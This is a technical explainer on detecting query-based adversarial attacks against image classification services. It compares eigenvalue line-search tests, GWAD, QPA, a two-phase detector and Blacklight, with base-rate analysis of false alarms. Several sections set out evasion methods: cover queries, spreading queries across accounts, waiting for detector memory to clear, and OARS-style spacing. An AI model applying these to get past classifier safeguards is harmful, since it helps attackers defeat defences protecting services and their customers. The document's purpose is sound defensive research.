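An attacker can mix aligned queries with cover queries. Checking every subset of a batch for alignment would be the most thorough response, but Tondi and colleagues calculate that this would take more than 892 years for a batch of only 50 queries, at a million calculations per second. Computing the smallest eigenvalue avoids this search. If three queries in a batch of 300 are aligned, some combination of the 300 still nearly cancels, and the calculation finds it without needing to know which three they are.

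Tondi and colleagues simulated this case with two end pictures, their midpoint and 297 covers. Each picture had 400 numbers, and the variance of the pictures was ten times that of the rounding noise. Their tests could still detect the three aligned queries. At that ratio of 99 covers to each useful query, an attack of 1,205 queries would grow to 120,500, and these tests might still detect it.

The margin in that simulation was narrow, however. With *N* independent queries of *L* numbers each and a variance of σ², the smallest eigenvalue is about

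σ² (1 − √(*N*/*L*))²,

because some combinations of many queries nearly cancel by chance. For 300 honest queries of 400 numbers it is about 0.18, and the three aligned queries lower it only to about 0.13. With 3,072 numbers, as in a CIFAR-10 picture, the same formulas give 4.7 for honest queries and 0.58 with the aligned ones. Larger pictures therefore make the test much more reliable, if their numbers really are independent.

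The formula also limits the size of a batch, because the smallest eigenvalue is zero even for honest users once there are as many queries as pixel values in an image. Tondi and colleagues point out that a large batch may also give the attacker time to finish before the test runs. If batches are small, an attacker can spread the search so thinly that no batch contains three aligned queries.

They also proved that, as the pictures get larger, three aligned queries are enough for an idealised detector that already knows which queries would lie on the line, even among an enormous number of covers. At the simulation's settings, the limit in their proof is about 10³⁵ queries. The closeness test, which Tondi and colleagues had analysed in 2015, has a weaker guarantee, which requires the number of attack queries to grow faster than the logarithm of the number of values in a picture.

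This contrast is weaker in practice than in theory. Nobody can build the idealised detector, and Tondi and colleagues had no proof for the smallest-eigenvalue test because the necessary statistics were an open problem. The logarithm also grows slowly, from 6.0 for a picture of 400 numbers to 10.6 for one of 40,000. A detector may also catch attacks that its guarantee doesn't cover.

### Real photographs and newer attacks

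The simulations assumed that every pixel value in a picture varies independently, like random noise. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a photograph has far fewer independent values than pixels. Tondi and colleagues say their assumptions are "far from holding" for real images.

Tondi and colleagues tested this on 1,338 photographs, which they converted to greyscale and cut into square blocks. Each batch had eight blocks, and in the hostile batches four of them came from a line search. They compared the smallest eigenvalues of honest and hostile batches on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 0.69 means no overlap. The separation was 0.15 for blocks of 256 pixels, 0.20 for 1,024 and 0.26 for 4,096. It improved with block size, as the theory predicts, but the two kinds of batch still overlapped a good deal. The researchers had chosen small blocks partly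 to make this overlap visible, and they expected better results with full pictures. They did not measure a false positive rate on real photographs.

They also left out the 5% of blocks with the least variation, because flat areas can look like an attack. Benign near-duplicates would cause the same problem. If A and B are two stills from a fixed camera, A − B is almost zero everywhere and the smallest eigenvalue falls to nearly zero, as it does for a blend. A slow dissolve between two film scenes would be worse, because its frames actually lie on a line.

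Line searches also make up a small part of many newer attacks. In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) counted how six attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier spent their queries. Line searches accounted for 28% of the queries in one attack, 4% in HopSkipJumpAttack, and at most 0.5% in the other four, two of which used none. At 4%, an attack of 1,205 queries would include about 48 from line searches, which could be enough for a test that needs three. But most of the queries in all six attacks were small probes to estimate which way to move, and their geometry is different.

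### The angle between one change and the next

Park and colleagues look for that geometry with a detector called GWAD. It ignores the pictures themselves and examines how each query changes from the last. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are three consecutive queries, the two changes are

δ₁ = *x*₂ − *x*₁ and δ₂ = *x*₃ − *x*₂.

The delta similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

*DS* = (δ₁ · δ₂) / (‖δ₁‖ ‖δ₂‖).

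The cosine of the angle between two consecutive changes is 1 if the second continues in the same direction as the first, −1 if it goes straight back, and 0 if the two are at right angles. The halving search produces only 1 and −1, because every query lies on one line. The search moves from 0.5 down to 0.25 and back up to 0.375, which gives −1. Later it moves down twice, from 0.375 to 0.3125 and then to 0.2813, which gives 1.

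Random probes around a point *x* also produce a predictable value. Call the probes *x* + *u*₁, *x* + *u*₂ and *x* + *u*₃. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random changes of this kind have almost the same length *r* and are almost at right angles to one another. The changes between queries are *u*₂ − *u*₁ and *u*₃ − *u*₂. Each has length √2 *r*, and their product is −*r*², so

*DS* = −*r*² / (2*r*²) = −0.5.

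HopSkipJumpAttack sends probes like these. The NES attack instead follows each probe with its mirror image (*x* + *u*₁, then *x* − *u*₁), and the same calculation gives −0.707.

Three unrelated photographs also have an average close to −0.5, for much the same reason. On CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues measured an average of −0.494 for innocent queries. But the innocent values were more spread out, with a standard deviation of about 0.39, because photographs vary in contrast and often share features such as a bright sky. For random probes with 3,072 numbers, the theoretical standard deviation is only about 0.014. The attack therefore appears as a tall, narrow spike in the distribution of values, and GWAD needs many values to recognise it.

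GWAD collects the last 256 values in a histogram and passes it to a small neural network trained to recognize the patterns of six attacks. To train the network, Park and colleagues ran each attack on ten CIFAR-10 pictures and took 150 histograms from each run. For the benign examples, they drew random values from four bell curves rather than using real customers' queries.

### How well GWAD did

Park and colleagues ran sequences of 100,000 queries from each of the six attacks against a CIFAR-10 classifier and an ImageNet classifier, and checked GWAD's output at 500 random points per attack. GWAD detected that an attack was under way in at least 99.4% of these checks, even though its network was trained only on CIFAR-10 attacks. It also detected QEBA and SurFree, two attacks absent from its training data, at every check. On the Boundary Attack, it scored 99.98%, compared with 24% for Blacklight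 and 38% for PIHA. These percentages are not quite comparable, because Blacklight and PIHA evaluate one query at a time, whereas each GWAD result draws on 258 consecutive queries.

The table shows the share of innocent pictures that caused a false alarm.

| Innocent pictures | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, shuffled | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet, shuffled | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
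| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% |
| Infrared pictures from aircraft | 16.92% | not applicable | 1.29% |
| Heads from films, moderately similar | 0.71% | 2.25% | 0% |
| Heads from films, nearly identical frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

GWAD did much better than the similarity detectors on the street scenes and infrared pictures, but only somewhat better on nearly identical film frames. A customer who uploads such frames would set off an alarm almost immediately.

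The test pictures did not include stills from a fixed camera, such as one watching a car park, which might be even harder for GWAD. If nothing in the scene moves, the stills differ only by the random noise of the camera's sensor. Three successive stills therefore show one scene with three independent random changes, which is also what HopSkipJumpAttack sends. Their delta similarity would be about −0.5, with hardly any spread. Image compression would alter the noise and might make the match less exact, but a service with many camera customers would need to test this before using GWAD.

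### Attacks adapted to GWAD

An attacker can weaken the spike by mixing cover queries in with the attack queries. GWAD still detected the tested attacks every time with up to 1.5 cover queries per attack query, and it detected about 80% with two. It detected almost nothing with ten, sent in blocks of 100 cover queries and 10 attack queries. In each cycle of 110 queries, only eight sets of three consecutive queries consist entirely of attack queries.

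Park and colleagues developed GWAD+ in response, which first compares the outlines in each picture with those in the last 100 queries. It discards pictures that match none of them and examines the changes among the rest. This raised detection to at least 99.2% against the same ten-to-one attack. But GWAD+, like a similarity detector, checks only recent queries, so an attacker who sent more than 100 covers between single probes might avoid it. Camera stills would also pass the first step, and Park and colleagues gave no false positive rate for the combined version.

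Larger steps can defeat a similarity detector but don't help much against GWAD. An attack called OARS uses a detector's refusals to learn how far apart its queries must be. Versions of it succeeded on 75% to 98% of pictures against Blacklight and 71% to 100% against PIHA. Against GWAD, three of the four versions never succeeded and the fourth succeeded 5% of the time. The formula helps explain this, because doubling the size of every probe leaves the angles between them unchanged. These results are weaker evidence of how GWAD would handle an attack designed for it, since OARS adjusts distances and such an attack would need to change the angles.

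Park and colleagues tried two changes of that kind. Randomly varying the size of the probes by a factor of up to three left detection above 99%. Large enough shifts in the average of the random changes weakened GWAD, but they also weakened the attacks. At the largest shift, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 62% of pictures and NES on 10%, compared with 98% or more normally.

Li, Zhang and colleagues use more of the history in their own detector, QPA, which links each query to the most similar earlier one. An attack grows into a tree as it probes repeatedly around one point, then moves to a new point and does the same there. Innocent queries form looser groups. A statistical test discards most of these, and a neural network examines the shape of the groups that remain. The researchers report a false positive rate of 0.04%, and OARS attacks succeeded 4% of the time against QPA, compared with 78%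 against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. The trees take up too much memory to keep indefinitely, so QPA clears its records periodically.

### Following the probabilities over time

Lee and colleagues designed their two-phase detector to handle fixed cameras. It first looks for groups of similar queries, using a looser standard than Blacklight's, even though many of these groups will be innocent. It then checks whether the classifier's soft labels within each group follow a pattern over time.

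In the second phase, the detector takes the class that the classifier gave to the first query in the group and lists that class's probability for every query in order. An attacker trying to change a "cat" into something else will tend to push the probability of "cat" down, so each value is close to the one before. The stills of an empty car park might all have a probability near 0.98, with small random differences unrelated to the previous still.

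The Ljung–Box test measures this dependence. If *r*ₖ is the correlation between values *k* places apart in a list of *n*, the test calculates

*Q* = *n*(*n* + 2) Σ *r*ₖ² / (*n* − *k*), summed from *k* = 1 to *h*,

where *h* is the greatest gap it considers. It then works out how often a list with no dependence would produce a *Q* at least that large. Lee and colleagues' detector raises an alarm if the chance is below 2.5%, and needs at least 15 similar queries.

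Suppose the probability of "cat" falls evenly from 0.94 to 0.52 over 15 queries. The correlation between neighbouring values is then 0.8. Considering only neighbours, *Q* is 15 × 17 × 0.64/14, or about 11.7. Independent values would reach that about 6 times in 10,000, so the alarm fires. For the car park, the alarm would fire only if the correlation between neighbours were above about 0.53 or below about −0.53.

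Whether real cameras produce independent values is an open question. Lee and colleagues credit their stills to Chan and Vasconcelos (2005), whose *Probabilistic Kernels for the Classification of Auto-Regressive Visual Processes* models video as a process in which each frame depends on earlier ones. A cloud that darkens the car park for a minute could also lower the probability for several stills in a row.

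Some of the variation between frames looks like noise. *Multi-label Video Classification for Underwater Ship Inspection* (2023) describes a classifier whose confidence was 0.12 for one frame and 0.81 for a nearly identical frame eight frames later. Its confidence was steadier in another part of the video. *Why is the video analytics accuracy fluctuating* (2022) found noticeable changes in accuracy between consecutive frames of one scene, and examined lighting, compression, motion and camera settings as causes. Lighting and settings can stay altered for many frames, so they could create the same dependence that the test is meant to detect.

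### What the figures of 0.97 and 0.42 compare

In their summary, Lee and colleagues report a true positive rate of 1.00, compared with 0.97 for earlier detectors, and a false positive rate of 0.06, compared with 0.42. Both earlier figures are for Blacklight, but the 0.97 comes from CIFAR-10 and the 0.42 from ImageNet, which the table lists separately. Each figure is an average over five attacks, and Lee and colleagues searched for the settings used in the tuned version of Blacklight.

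| Pictures | Detector | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, tuned | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Two-phase | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet | Blacklight | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | Blacklight, tuned | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet | Two-phase | 1.00 | 0.06 |

The two-phase detector did better on both sets of pictures, but it is unclear what the false positive column measures, because Lee and colleagues define the rate once as the share of innocent queries that were flagged and once as the share of flagged queries that were innocent. The figures of 0.42 and 0.06 probably follow the second definition, meaning that 42% of Blacklight's alarms were false, compared with 6% of the two-phase detector's. Under the first definition, Blacklight would have flagged 42% of the 5,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures and 2,000 camera stills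 combined. Even if it had flagged every still, that total would include 940 ordinary pictures, or about 19% of them, whereas Park and colleagues found that it flags only 0.16% of such pictures.

This test was also easier for the second phase because Lee and colleagues shuffled the stills, which removed any dependence on the previous frame, but kept the attack queries in order. They then ran a fairer test with 100 sequences of 50 successive stills. The two-phase detector flagged none of them on either classifier, while Blacklight flagged all 100 on CIFAR-10 and 96 on ImageNet. The two-phase detector also flagged none of 100 sequences of one picture with random noise added, and caught all 100 attack sequences.

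A camera that runs all day is a harder case than 50 stills. At the 2.5% cut-off, Lee and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 2% of innocent sequences. A camera that sends a still every five seconds produces 1,152 groups of 15 a day. If the detector tested each group once, that rate would mean about 23 false alarms a day. A stricter cut-off would reduce this, but it would also miss many short attack sequences. At 1%, the test caught only 52% of attack sequences of length 15.

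The attack sequences also covered only the first 50 queries of each attack, when the search often moves a long way. Later, HopSkipJumpAttack sends long rounds of random probes that don't depend on one another's results, so their probabilities could vary as randomly as the camera's. The detector needed an average of 20 queries to recognise an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, so it would usually fire before those rounds mattered, unless the attacker had done the early part of the search elsewhere.

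### Similar pictures that a fast search misses

The first phase has to compare each query with many others, which would be too slow to do exactly. Lee and colleagues define the ideal similarity measure as the smallest distance between any part of one picture and any part of the other, so two pictures that share one region would match even if their backgrounds differ. Fast detectors approximate this measure by checking only a sample of the parts, so they can miss similar pictures.

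Lee and colleagues give a formula for the chance of a miss. If a picture has *N* parts, the detector samples *r* of them, and α pairs are equally good closest matches, the chance that the sample contains none of those matches is about

((*N* − *r*)/*N*)^α.

With the CIFAR-10 settings, *N* is 203 and *r* is 45. If a query has only one close match, a sample misses it about 78% of the time. If it has ten, a sample misses all of them about 8% of the time. An attacker therefore benefits from having fewer close matches, and small scattered changes can reduce their number.

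Blacklight's fingerprints are particularly sensitive to such changes, because altering one number changes the hash of a whole segment. Two pictures can therefore match on 95% of their numbers and share no 20-number segment. Lee and colleagues modified the Boundary Attack to exploit this. The modified attack evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings, without the many trial queries that OARS needs.

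Their own first phase rounds pixel values more coarsely, in steps of 80 instead of 50, and adds secret random choices to the rounding and to the selection of parts. Against this phase alone, OARS versions of two attacks failed on all 20 pictures from each collection, with up to 50,000 queries per picture. On ImageNet, the same attacks had succeeded against Blacklight on 35% and 55% of the pictures.

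### Pictures, order and probabilities

The line-search test needs the pictures themselves, but not the classifier's answers or the order of the queries, since shuffling a batch leaves the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix unchanged. At one byte per number, a batch of 300 ImageNet pictures takes up about 45 megabytes, so storing a separate batch for each account would soon become expensive. A service that stores only Blacklight's fingerprints, perhaps to protect its customers' privacy, could not run the test, because hashes don't preserve the values needed to calculate a covariance.

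GWAD needs less storage because it can keep just the last two pictures and 256 numbers for each stream of queries. But the queries must be in the right sequence, which is difficult if a service spreads requests over many servers and records times only to the nearest second. How much a wrong order matters depends on the attack. Random probes give −0.5 in any order, but the mirrored pairs in NES no longer give −0.707 if other queries come between them. When many customers share one stream, their queries also separate an attacker's probes, as covers do.

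Keeping a separate stream for each account avoids that mixing but leaves GWAD open to an attacker with several accounts. If five accounts split an attack of 1,205 queries evenly, each sends 241, too few to fill a histogram of 256 values. Park and colleagues detected HopSkipJumpAttack every time and another attack 99.4% of the time with as few as 16 queries, but they did not measure false alarms with histograms that small.

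The two-phase detector needs both the order of the queries and the soft labels, which are the probabilities the classifier assigns to each class. A company that runs its own neural network always has these probabilities, although it may have to start recording them. A company that buys its classifications from a supplier may receive only the class. A security firm that screens incoming traffic sees no probabilities unless the service shares them. Some filters don't produce probabilities at all, such as those that only check whether a file matches an entry on a list.

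## On the same traffic, when do the two kinds of alarm disagree?

Suppose an image classification service has four users. The figures are only an illustration.

- A labelling company sends 50,000 distinct photographs a day.
- A fast attacker sends 10,000 near-duplicates in one hour.
- A slow attacker sends 20 near-duplicates a day for 60 days.
- A fixed camera sends 1,440 similar frames a day, one a minute.

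The service runs three alarms. The volume alarm fires when an account sends more than 5,000 requests in a day. The similarity detector compares each query with everything the service received in the last 60 days. It flags 0.1% of unrelated photographs and 97% of attack queries, which is about Blacklight's detection rate against HopSkipJumpAttack. The margin detector groups each account's queries into batches of 100 and fires as soon as 14 in a batch fall in a narrow band around the decision boundary. The band contains 5% of ordinary photographs and 80% of attack queries.

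| User | Volume alarm | Similarity detector | Margin detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling company | Fires every day, at ten times the limit | Flags about 50 photographs a day by chance | Fires by chance about once in four days |
| Fast attacker | Fires after half an hour | Fires within seconds, because the queries are alike | Fires within seconds, because most queries are in the band |
| Slow attacker | Never fires, at 0.4% of the limit | Fires on the first day and flags about 19 queries a day | Fires on the first day, at about the 18th query |
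| Fixed camera | Never fires, at 29% of the limit | Flags nearly every frame | Stays silent while the scene is easy to classify |

All three alarms detect the fast attacker, but the volume alarm goes off too late. At HopSkipJumpAttack's average of about 1,200 queries per picture, the attacker could finish four searches in half an hour.

The alarms disagree about the slow attacker and the labelling company. The attacker sends 1,200 queries in all, about enough for one search, and any volume limit low enough to stop them would be too strict for ordinary customers. The labelling company exceeds the limit only because it has a lot of photographs. The service would probably sell it a higher limit, and anyone who took over its account could then send 50,000 near-duplicates a day without setting off the volume alarm.

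The margin detector does best here, partly because the example suits it. The wildlife group would set it off constantly. The camera would also set it off if the classifier's scores for the scene stayed in the band for 14 minutes at dusk, because that would be 14 frames in a row.

Ranking accounts by their number of similarity flags has the same weakness as a volume alarm. The labelling company gets about 50 flags a day and the slow attacker about 19, so an operator who started with the most-flagged accounts would investigate the attacker last. Ranking by the share of queries flagged fixes this, because the detector flags 97% of the attacker's queries and 0.1% of the company's. It still doesn't clear the camera, because the detector flags close to 100% of its queries.

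### Changing the pictures or the pace

The disagreement comes from what each alarm calculates. Each query in the service's record has a picture *x*ᵢ and an arrival time *t*ᵢ. The volume alarm calculates

the number of queries with *t* − 1 day < *t*ᵢ ≤ *t*,

which doesn't involve the pictures. The similarity detector calculates, for each new query *i*,

the smallest distance between *x*ᵢ and any earlier *x*ⱼ with *t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ ≤ 60 days,

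which involves the times only to decide which pictures are still on record.

If the fast attacker's 10,000 queries were unrelated photographs sent at the same times, the volume alarm would still fire at the same moment, but the similarity detector's flags would drop from about 9,700 to about 10.

Slowing the attack down has the opposite effect. The fast attacker sends 1,200 queries in a little over seven minutes, and the slow attacker takes 60 days to send them. The highest daily count falls from 1,200 to 20, but the distances between the pictures don't change, so the detector flags the same queries as before, as long as the earlier queries stay in memory. Slowing down doesn't help the attacker against the margin detector either.

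An attacker can avoid a volume alarm by spreading the queries over a longer time. Avoiding a similarity detector requires sending pictures that are less alike, and these may reveal less about the boundary.

### How often is a flag correct?

A false positive rate of 0.1% per query gives the labelling company 50 false flags a day. If the service banned accounts at the first flag, the company would be banned after about half an hour on average. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work on detecting adversarial examples that accepted a rate of about 5%, which would give this company 2,500 false flags a day.

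Small customers would set off false alarms too. Lee and colleagues gave Blacklight 100 sequences of 50 ordinary ImageNet pictures each, and it flagged 18 of the sequences. A false positive rate of 0.4% per query is enough to flag that many.

The chance that a flag is correct also depends on how much of the traffic is hostile. If *s* is the share of queries that come from attacks, *D* the share of those that the detector flags, and *F* the share of innocent queries that it flags, then

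P(attack | flag) = *sD* / (*sD* + (1 − *s*)*F*).

With *D* at 97% and *F* at 0.1%, a million queries produce these flags:

| Share of traffic from attacks | Correct flags | False flags | Chance that a flag is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,700 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 97 | 1,000 | 9% |

The detector is equally good in both rows. At the lower share, catching every attack query would raise the last figure only from 8.8% to 9.1%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%.

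Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), made the same calculation for computer break-ins, using the example of a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 records for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Axelsson also cites research on operators of power stations and paper mills, which suggests that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

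These calculations treat all innocent queries alike, but one unusual customer can produce most of the false flags. On a day with only the labelling company, the slow attacker and the camera, the detector would raise about 1,509 flags, of which 19 would be correct and about 1,440 would come from the camera. Without the camera, 28% of the flags would be correct instead of 1.3%.

Published tests often contain far more attack traffic than a service would see. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision, the share of alarms that are correct, but warns that it is misleading when attacks are overrepresented in the test. In the main test by Lee and colleagues, about one query in eight came from an attack. Their figures probably mean that 6% of their two-phase detector's ImageNet alarms were false, in which case it flagged about 0.9% of innocent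 queries. If attacks made up 0.01% of traffic, the same detection rates would make about 99% of its alarms false. This estimate is pessimistic for most services, since more than a quarter of the innocent pictures were camera stills.

Several flags on one account are much better evidence than one. Suppose the service reviews an account when the detector flags at least 3 of 20 successive queries. If false flags occur independently, about one innocent batch in 900,000 reaches three, so the service would review the labelling company's account about once a year. It would review the slow attacker's account on the first day. It would also review the camera's account within minutes, because the camera's false flags are not independent.

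### What a lower false positive rate costs

A service can reduce false flags by requiring queries to be closer together to count as a match, but it then misses attackers who spread their probes more widely. Hooda and colleagues set out to prove how much this trade-off limits any similarity detector.

They start with a simplified detector that rounds every number in a picture to the nearest whole number and flags a query if the result exactly matches an earlier one. Innocent pictures scatter around whole-number points, and a false positive occurs when the scatter carries a picture across a rounding line. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation *β*. For a picture with only one number, the detection rate is at most

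1 − 2(1 − Φ(0.5/*β*))(1 − *α*),

where *α* is the false positive rate and Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *z*. With *α* at 0.1%, the limit is 95% when *β* is 0.25 and 68% when *β* is 0.5. Wider probes are harder to catch, and a lower *α* also lowers the limit.

The published formula gives too loose an upper limit on detection for images with many pixel values. It uses the probability that every value crosses a rounding boundary, although one crossing is enough to break an exact match. The limit is still valid, but it is uninformative for a CIFAR-10 image because it allows a detection rate of practically 100%.

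Their general limit on the noise a detector can catch, (*K*ᵤ/*K*ₗ) × *M*/(1 − *α*), applies when the detector flags two pictures whose features are within a threshold *τ*. Here *K*ₗ and *K*ᵤ are the least and the most that the features stretch distances. The proof has three steps:

1. The detector can catch a noisy copy only if the noise is no longer than *τ*/*K*ₗ, because longer noise always moves the features too far.
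2. It must flag any two innocent pictures closer than *τ*/*K*ᵤ. If innocent pictures are *M* apart on average, at most a fraction *M*/*a* of pairs can be farther apart than any distance *a*. A false positive rate of *α* therefore requires *τ* to be at most *K*ᵤ*M*/(1 − *α*).
3. Putting the largest permitted *τ* into the first step gives the limit.

This gives little help in choosing a threshold. If *M* is 10 and the features preserve distances exactly, the longest noise the detector could catch is 10.01 at a false positive rate of 0.1% and 10.001 at 0.01%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold barely changes the limit because the proof uses only the average distance between innocent pictures, while false alarms come from the closest pairs.

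The theorem's *α* is also the chance that two particular innocent pictures match, but a service compares each query with its whole record. After 60 days, the labelling company alone has 3 million photographs on record. To flag only 0.1% of its new photographs, the detector can match only about one innocent pair in 3 billion. A threshold that works with a one-day record may therefore cause many more false flags with a 60-day record.

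The experiments are more useful than the limit. As the noise increased, Blacklight and PIHA needed a higher false positive rate to catch the same share of copies, but Hooda and colleagues found that wider probes also gave the attacker a worse estimate of which way to move. Their proof of this second point fails as printed, because it implies that very small probes give an estimate of the right length, when the length would be close to zero. The measurements don't depend on the proof, and they agree with the analysis of HopSkipJumpAttack.

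A service can choose a threshold by measuring the false positive and detection rates at several settings on its own traffic. In an early version of the Blacklight paper, Li and colleagues made such a comparison on CIFAR-10. Lowering the number of shared hashes needed for a match from 25 to 15 raised the false positive rate from 0.0% to 0.74% of innocent queries. It didn't improve detection of attackers who kept to the usual limit on visible changes, because Blacklight already detected all of their attacks. When attackers were allowed four times as much change, the lower threshold raised detection of the Boundary Attack from 40% to 95%, but detection of HopSkipJumpAttack stayed at 40%. Each detection rate comes from only 20 attacks.

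At a false-flag rate of 0.74%, the labelling company would see 370 false flags a day. A service that only refuses flagged queries might accept that many to catch attackers who tolerate visible changes, but a service that bans accounts could not.

### Combining counts with clusters

The two obvious ways to combine a volume alarm with a similarity detector both do badly on the four users. If the service acts only when both alarms fire, it misses the slow attacker. If it acts when either fires, it acts against the labelling company and the camera.

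Combining similarity with closeness to the boundary works better because each signal flags different innocent customers. Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, including 10 attackers and 100 fixed cameras. A similarity detector flags all 110, so only 9% of the flagged accounts are attackers, and more similarity flags will never separate them from the cameras. If the margin detector then flags all the attackers and 5 of the cameras, 67% of the accounts flagged by both are attackers.

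The best published evidence for this approach comes from Lee and colleagues' two-phase detector, which combines similarity with the order of the soft labels. It caught every attack sequence in their tests without a false alarm. When they tuned Blacklight to flag no innocent sequences, it caught only 53 of 100 attack sequences on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) suggests running a margin detector alongside a test for line searches, but evaluates only the margin detector.

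Systems that combine several signals have also done well outside image classification. *MalProtect* (2023), a malware defence that combines several indicators, let at most about 18% of attacks through, compared with more than 60% in most cases for earlier stateful defences. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (2026) reports that a risk score built from several data streams, covering different time scales, made finding abuse ten times more effective. Both results are for whole systems, so they don't show how much combining signals contributed.

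Request counts can be nearly useless for telling two heavy users apart. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) simulates an honest heavy user and an account that is copying a language model. The honest user sends about 125 requests a day and the copier about 132. The copier's requests are more regular in timing and more repetitive in structure. The researchers built these differences into the simulation, so the simulation illustrates the idea but is not evidence that real users differ this way.

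The count is more useful for deciding how quickly to respond. If a reviewer doesn't look at the slow attacker's case until the next morning, the attacker gets at most 20 more of the 1,200 answers needed. The fast attacker could finish a search in seven minutes, so the service has to respond automatically. In both cases, it can refuse each flagged query immediately and decide later whether to close the account.

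*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies how long to wait before acting on an alarm when few users are attackers. In its simulations, a policy that calculates a waiting time did better than the common "m-strike" rule, which acts after a fixed number of alarms. Chen and colleagues suggest a delay for another reason. If the service bans an account after a random number of further queries, the attacker can't tell which query led to detection. The service could use the same delay to collect more evidence.

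Anthropic already uses several signals together, and says that the volume, structure and focus of prompts distinguished the campaigns to copy Claude from normal use. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites a report that classifiers now ban tens of thousands of accounts used in such campaigns, often within two hours of the start of a campaign, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. The effect on customers depends on how that rate is calculated. If it is a share of honest accounts, a service with 10 million of them could wrongly ban up to 10,000. If it is a share of bans, 50,000 bans would include fewer than 50 mistakes.

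## Can a patient or informed attacker hide a cluster?

A similarity detector can match a query only against queries it still stores. Li and colleagues expect a service to clear Blacklight's database every day or two, so an attacker can wait for old queries to be deleted.

### Waiting for the record to expire

Suppose the memory window lasts *w* days, and an attacker can send *k* near-duplicates per window from each of *m* accounts without setting off the detector. An attack of *Q* queries then takes *Qw*/(*km*) days. The table applies this formula to HopSkipJumpAttack's 1,205 queries and a two-day window.

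| What makes the detector fire | Near-duplicates allowed per window | Days with one account | Days with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 earlier near-duplicates from the same account | 50 | 48 | 5 |
| One earlier near-duplicate from anyone | 1 | 2,410 | 2,410 |

The first row describes the nearest-neighbour detector by Chen and colleagues. It lets through about 25 near-duplicates a day from each account, so an attacker with ten accounts finishes within a week. The second row describes a detector with a shared record, such as Blacklight. Against it, the attack takes 6.6 years, and extra accounts don't shorten that time.

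These estimates assume that all the attacker's queries resemble one another and that the detector never misses a match, both of which favour the defender. They also assume that the classifier stays the same for 6.6 years. This favours the attacker, because most services would retrain the classifier in that time and move the boundary.

Li and colleagues ran this kind of attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The attacker paused at each refusal and resumed after the database was next cleared. The table shows averages over 100 runs, with the times for a database cleared once a day.

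| Attack | Queries | Clearings needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 1,125 | 1,092 | 3 years |
| Boundary Attack | 6,160 | 2,285 | 6 years |
| ECO | 5,133 | 5,132 | 14 years |
| NES, soft labels | 12,695 | 11,471 | 31 years |
| NES, hard labels | 67,099 | 65,837 | 180 years |

With a two-day window, HopSkipJumpAttack would take about 6 years, close to the estimate of 6.6.

All five attacks had to produce a particular wrong class. An attacker who will accept any wrong class may need far less time. In the retest by Li, Zhang and colleagues, an untargeted version of SurFree needed 167 queries on average, and Blacklight first flagged it after about 10. If the attacker got 10 answers in every two-day window, the attack would take about a month. It would probably take longer, because later queries are closer together and easier to match.

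Waiting doesn't help an attacker if the detector keeps a fixed number of recent queries rather than all queries from a fixed period. GWAD, Park and colleagues' detector, examines the angles between successive changes and uses the last 258 queries, however old they are. This works only if the service keeps a separate stream for each account. In a shared stream of a million queries a day, 258 queries go by in about 22 seconds.

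### What a longer memory costs

A 30-day window would lengthen the one-match attack from 6.6 years to 99, and the month-long SurFree attack to more than a year. Most services could afford the storage. At 1.6 kilobytes per fingerprint, a service with a million queries a day would need 48 gigabytes for 30 days, and Facebook, with 300 million pictures a day, would need about 14 terabytes.

The other drawbacks of a longer record may matter more. It contains more innocent pictures that a new one could match by chance, so false positives rise. Li and colleagues also replace Blacklight's secret random values each time they clear the record, and fingerprints made with different secrets can't be compared. Keeping a longer record therefore means keeping the same secrets for longer, which gives an attacker more time to work them out.

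Customers' privacy also suffers. Someone who obtained both the database and the secrets could fingerprint a picture they already had and check whether anyone had submitted it, although they couldn't feasibly turn a fingerprint back into a picture. For a service that handles medical scans or identity documents, keeping a year of these records is riskier than keeping two days of them.

As a compromise, a service could keep only the flagged fingerprints each time it clears the rest. An attacker who continues until the first refusal leaves a flagged pair behind every time, and the next query would probably match it. If the detector flagged 0.4% of a million innocent queries a day, the kept fingerprints would add only about 2.3 gigabytes a year. Keeping them wouldn't catch an attacker who stops before the first refusal, and stills from a fixed camera would fill the long-term record.

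Lee and colleagues save memory differently. Their two-phase detector keeps a limited number of groups of similar queries and, when full, drops the group that has gone longest without a new member. In their tests, the records of past queries took up at most 7.5 megabytes. But how long the detector keeps an inactive group depends on the traffic. On a service with hundreds of cameras, new groups could push out a slow attacker's group within minutes.

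### Judging a group instead of a pair

An attacker who knows how a detector works can also try to keep queries far enough apart to avoid matches. In an early version of the Blacklight paper, Li and colleagues tested an attacker who knew every setting except the secret values. The attacker had to make larger and larger changes to avoid matches. These changes exceeded the permitted limit after 23 queries if no hash could repeat, or after 533 if the attacker stayed just below the alarm threshold. Li and colleagues concluded that this evasion was impractical, but the modified Boundary Attack by Lee and colleagues later evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings.

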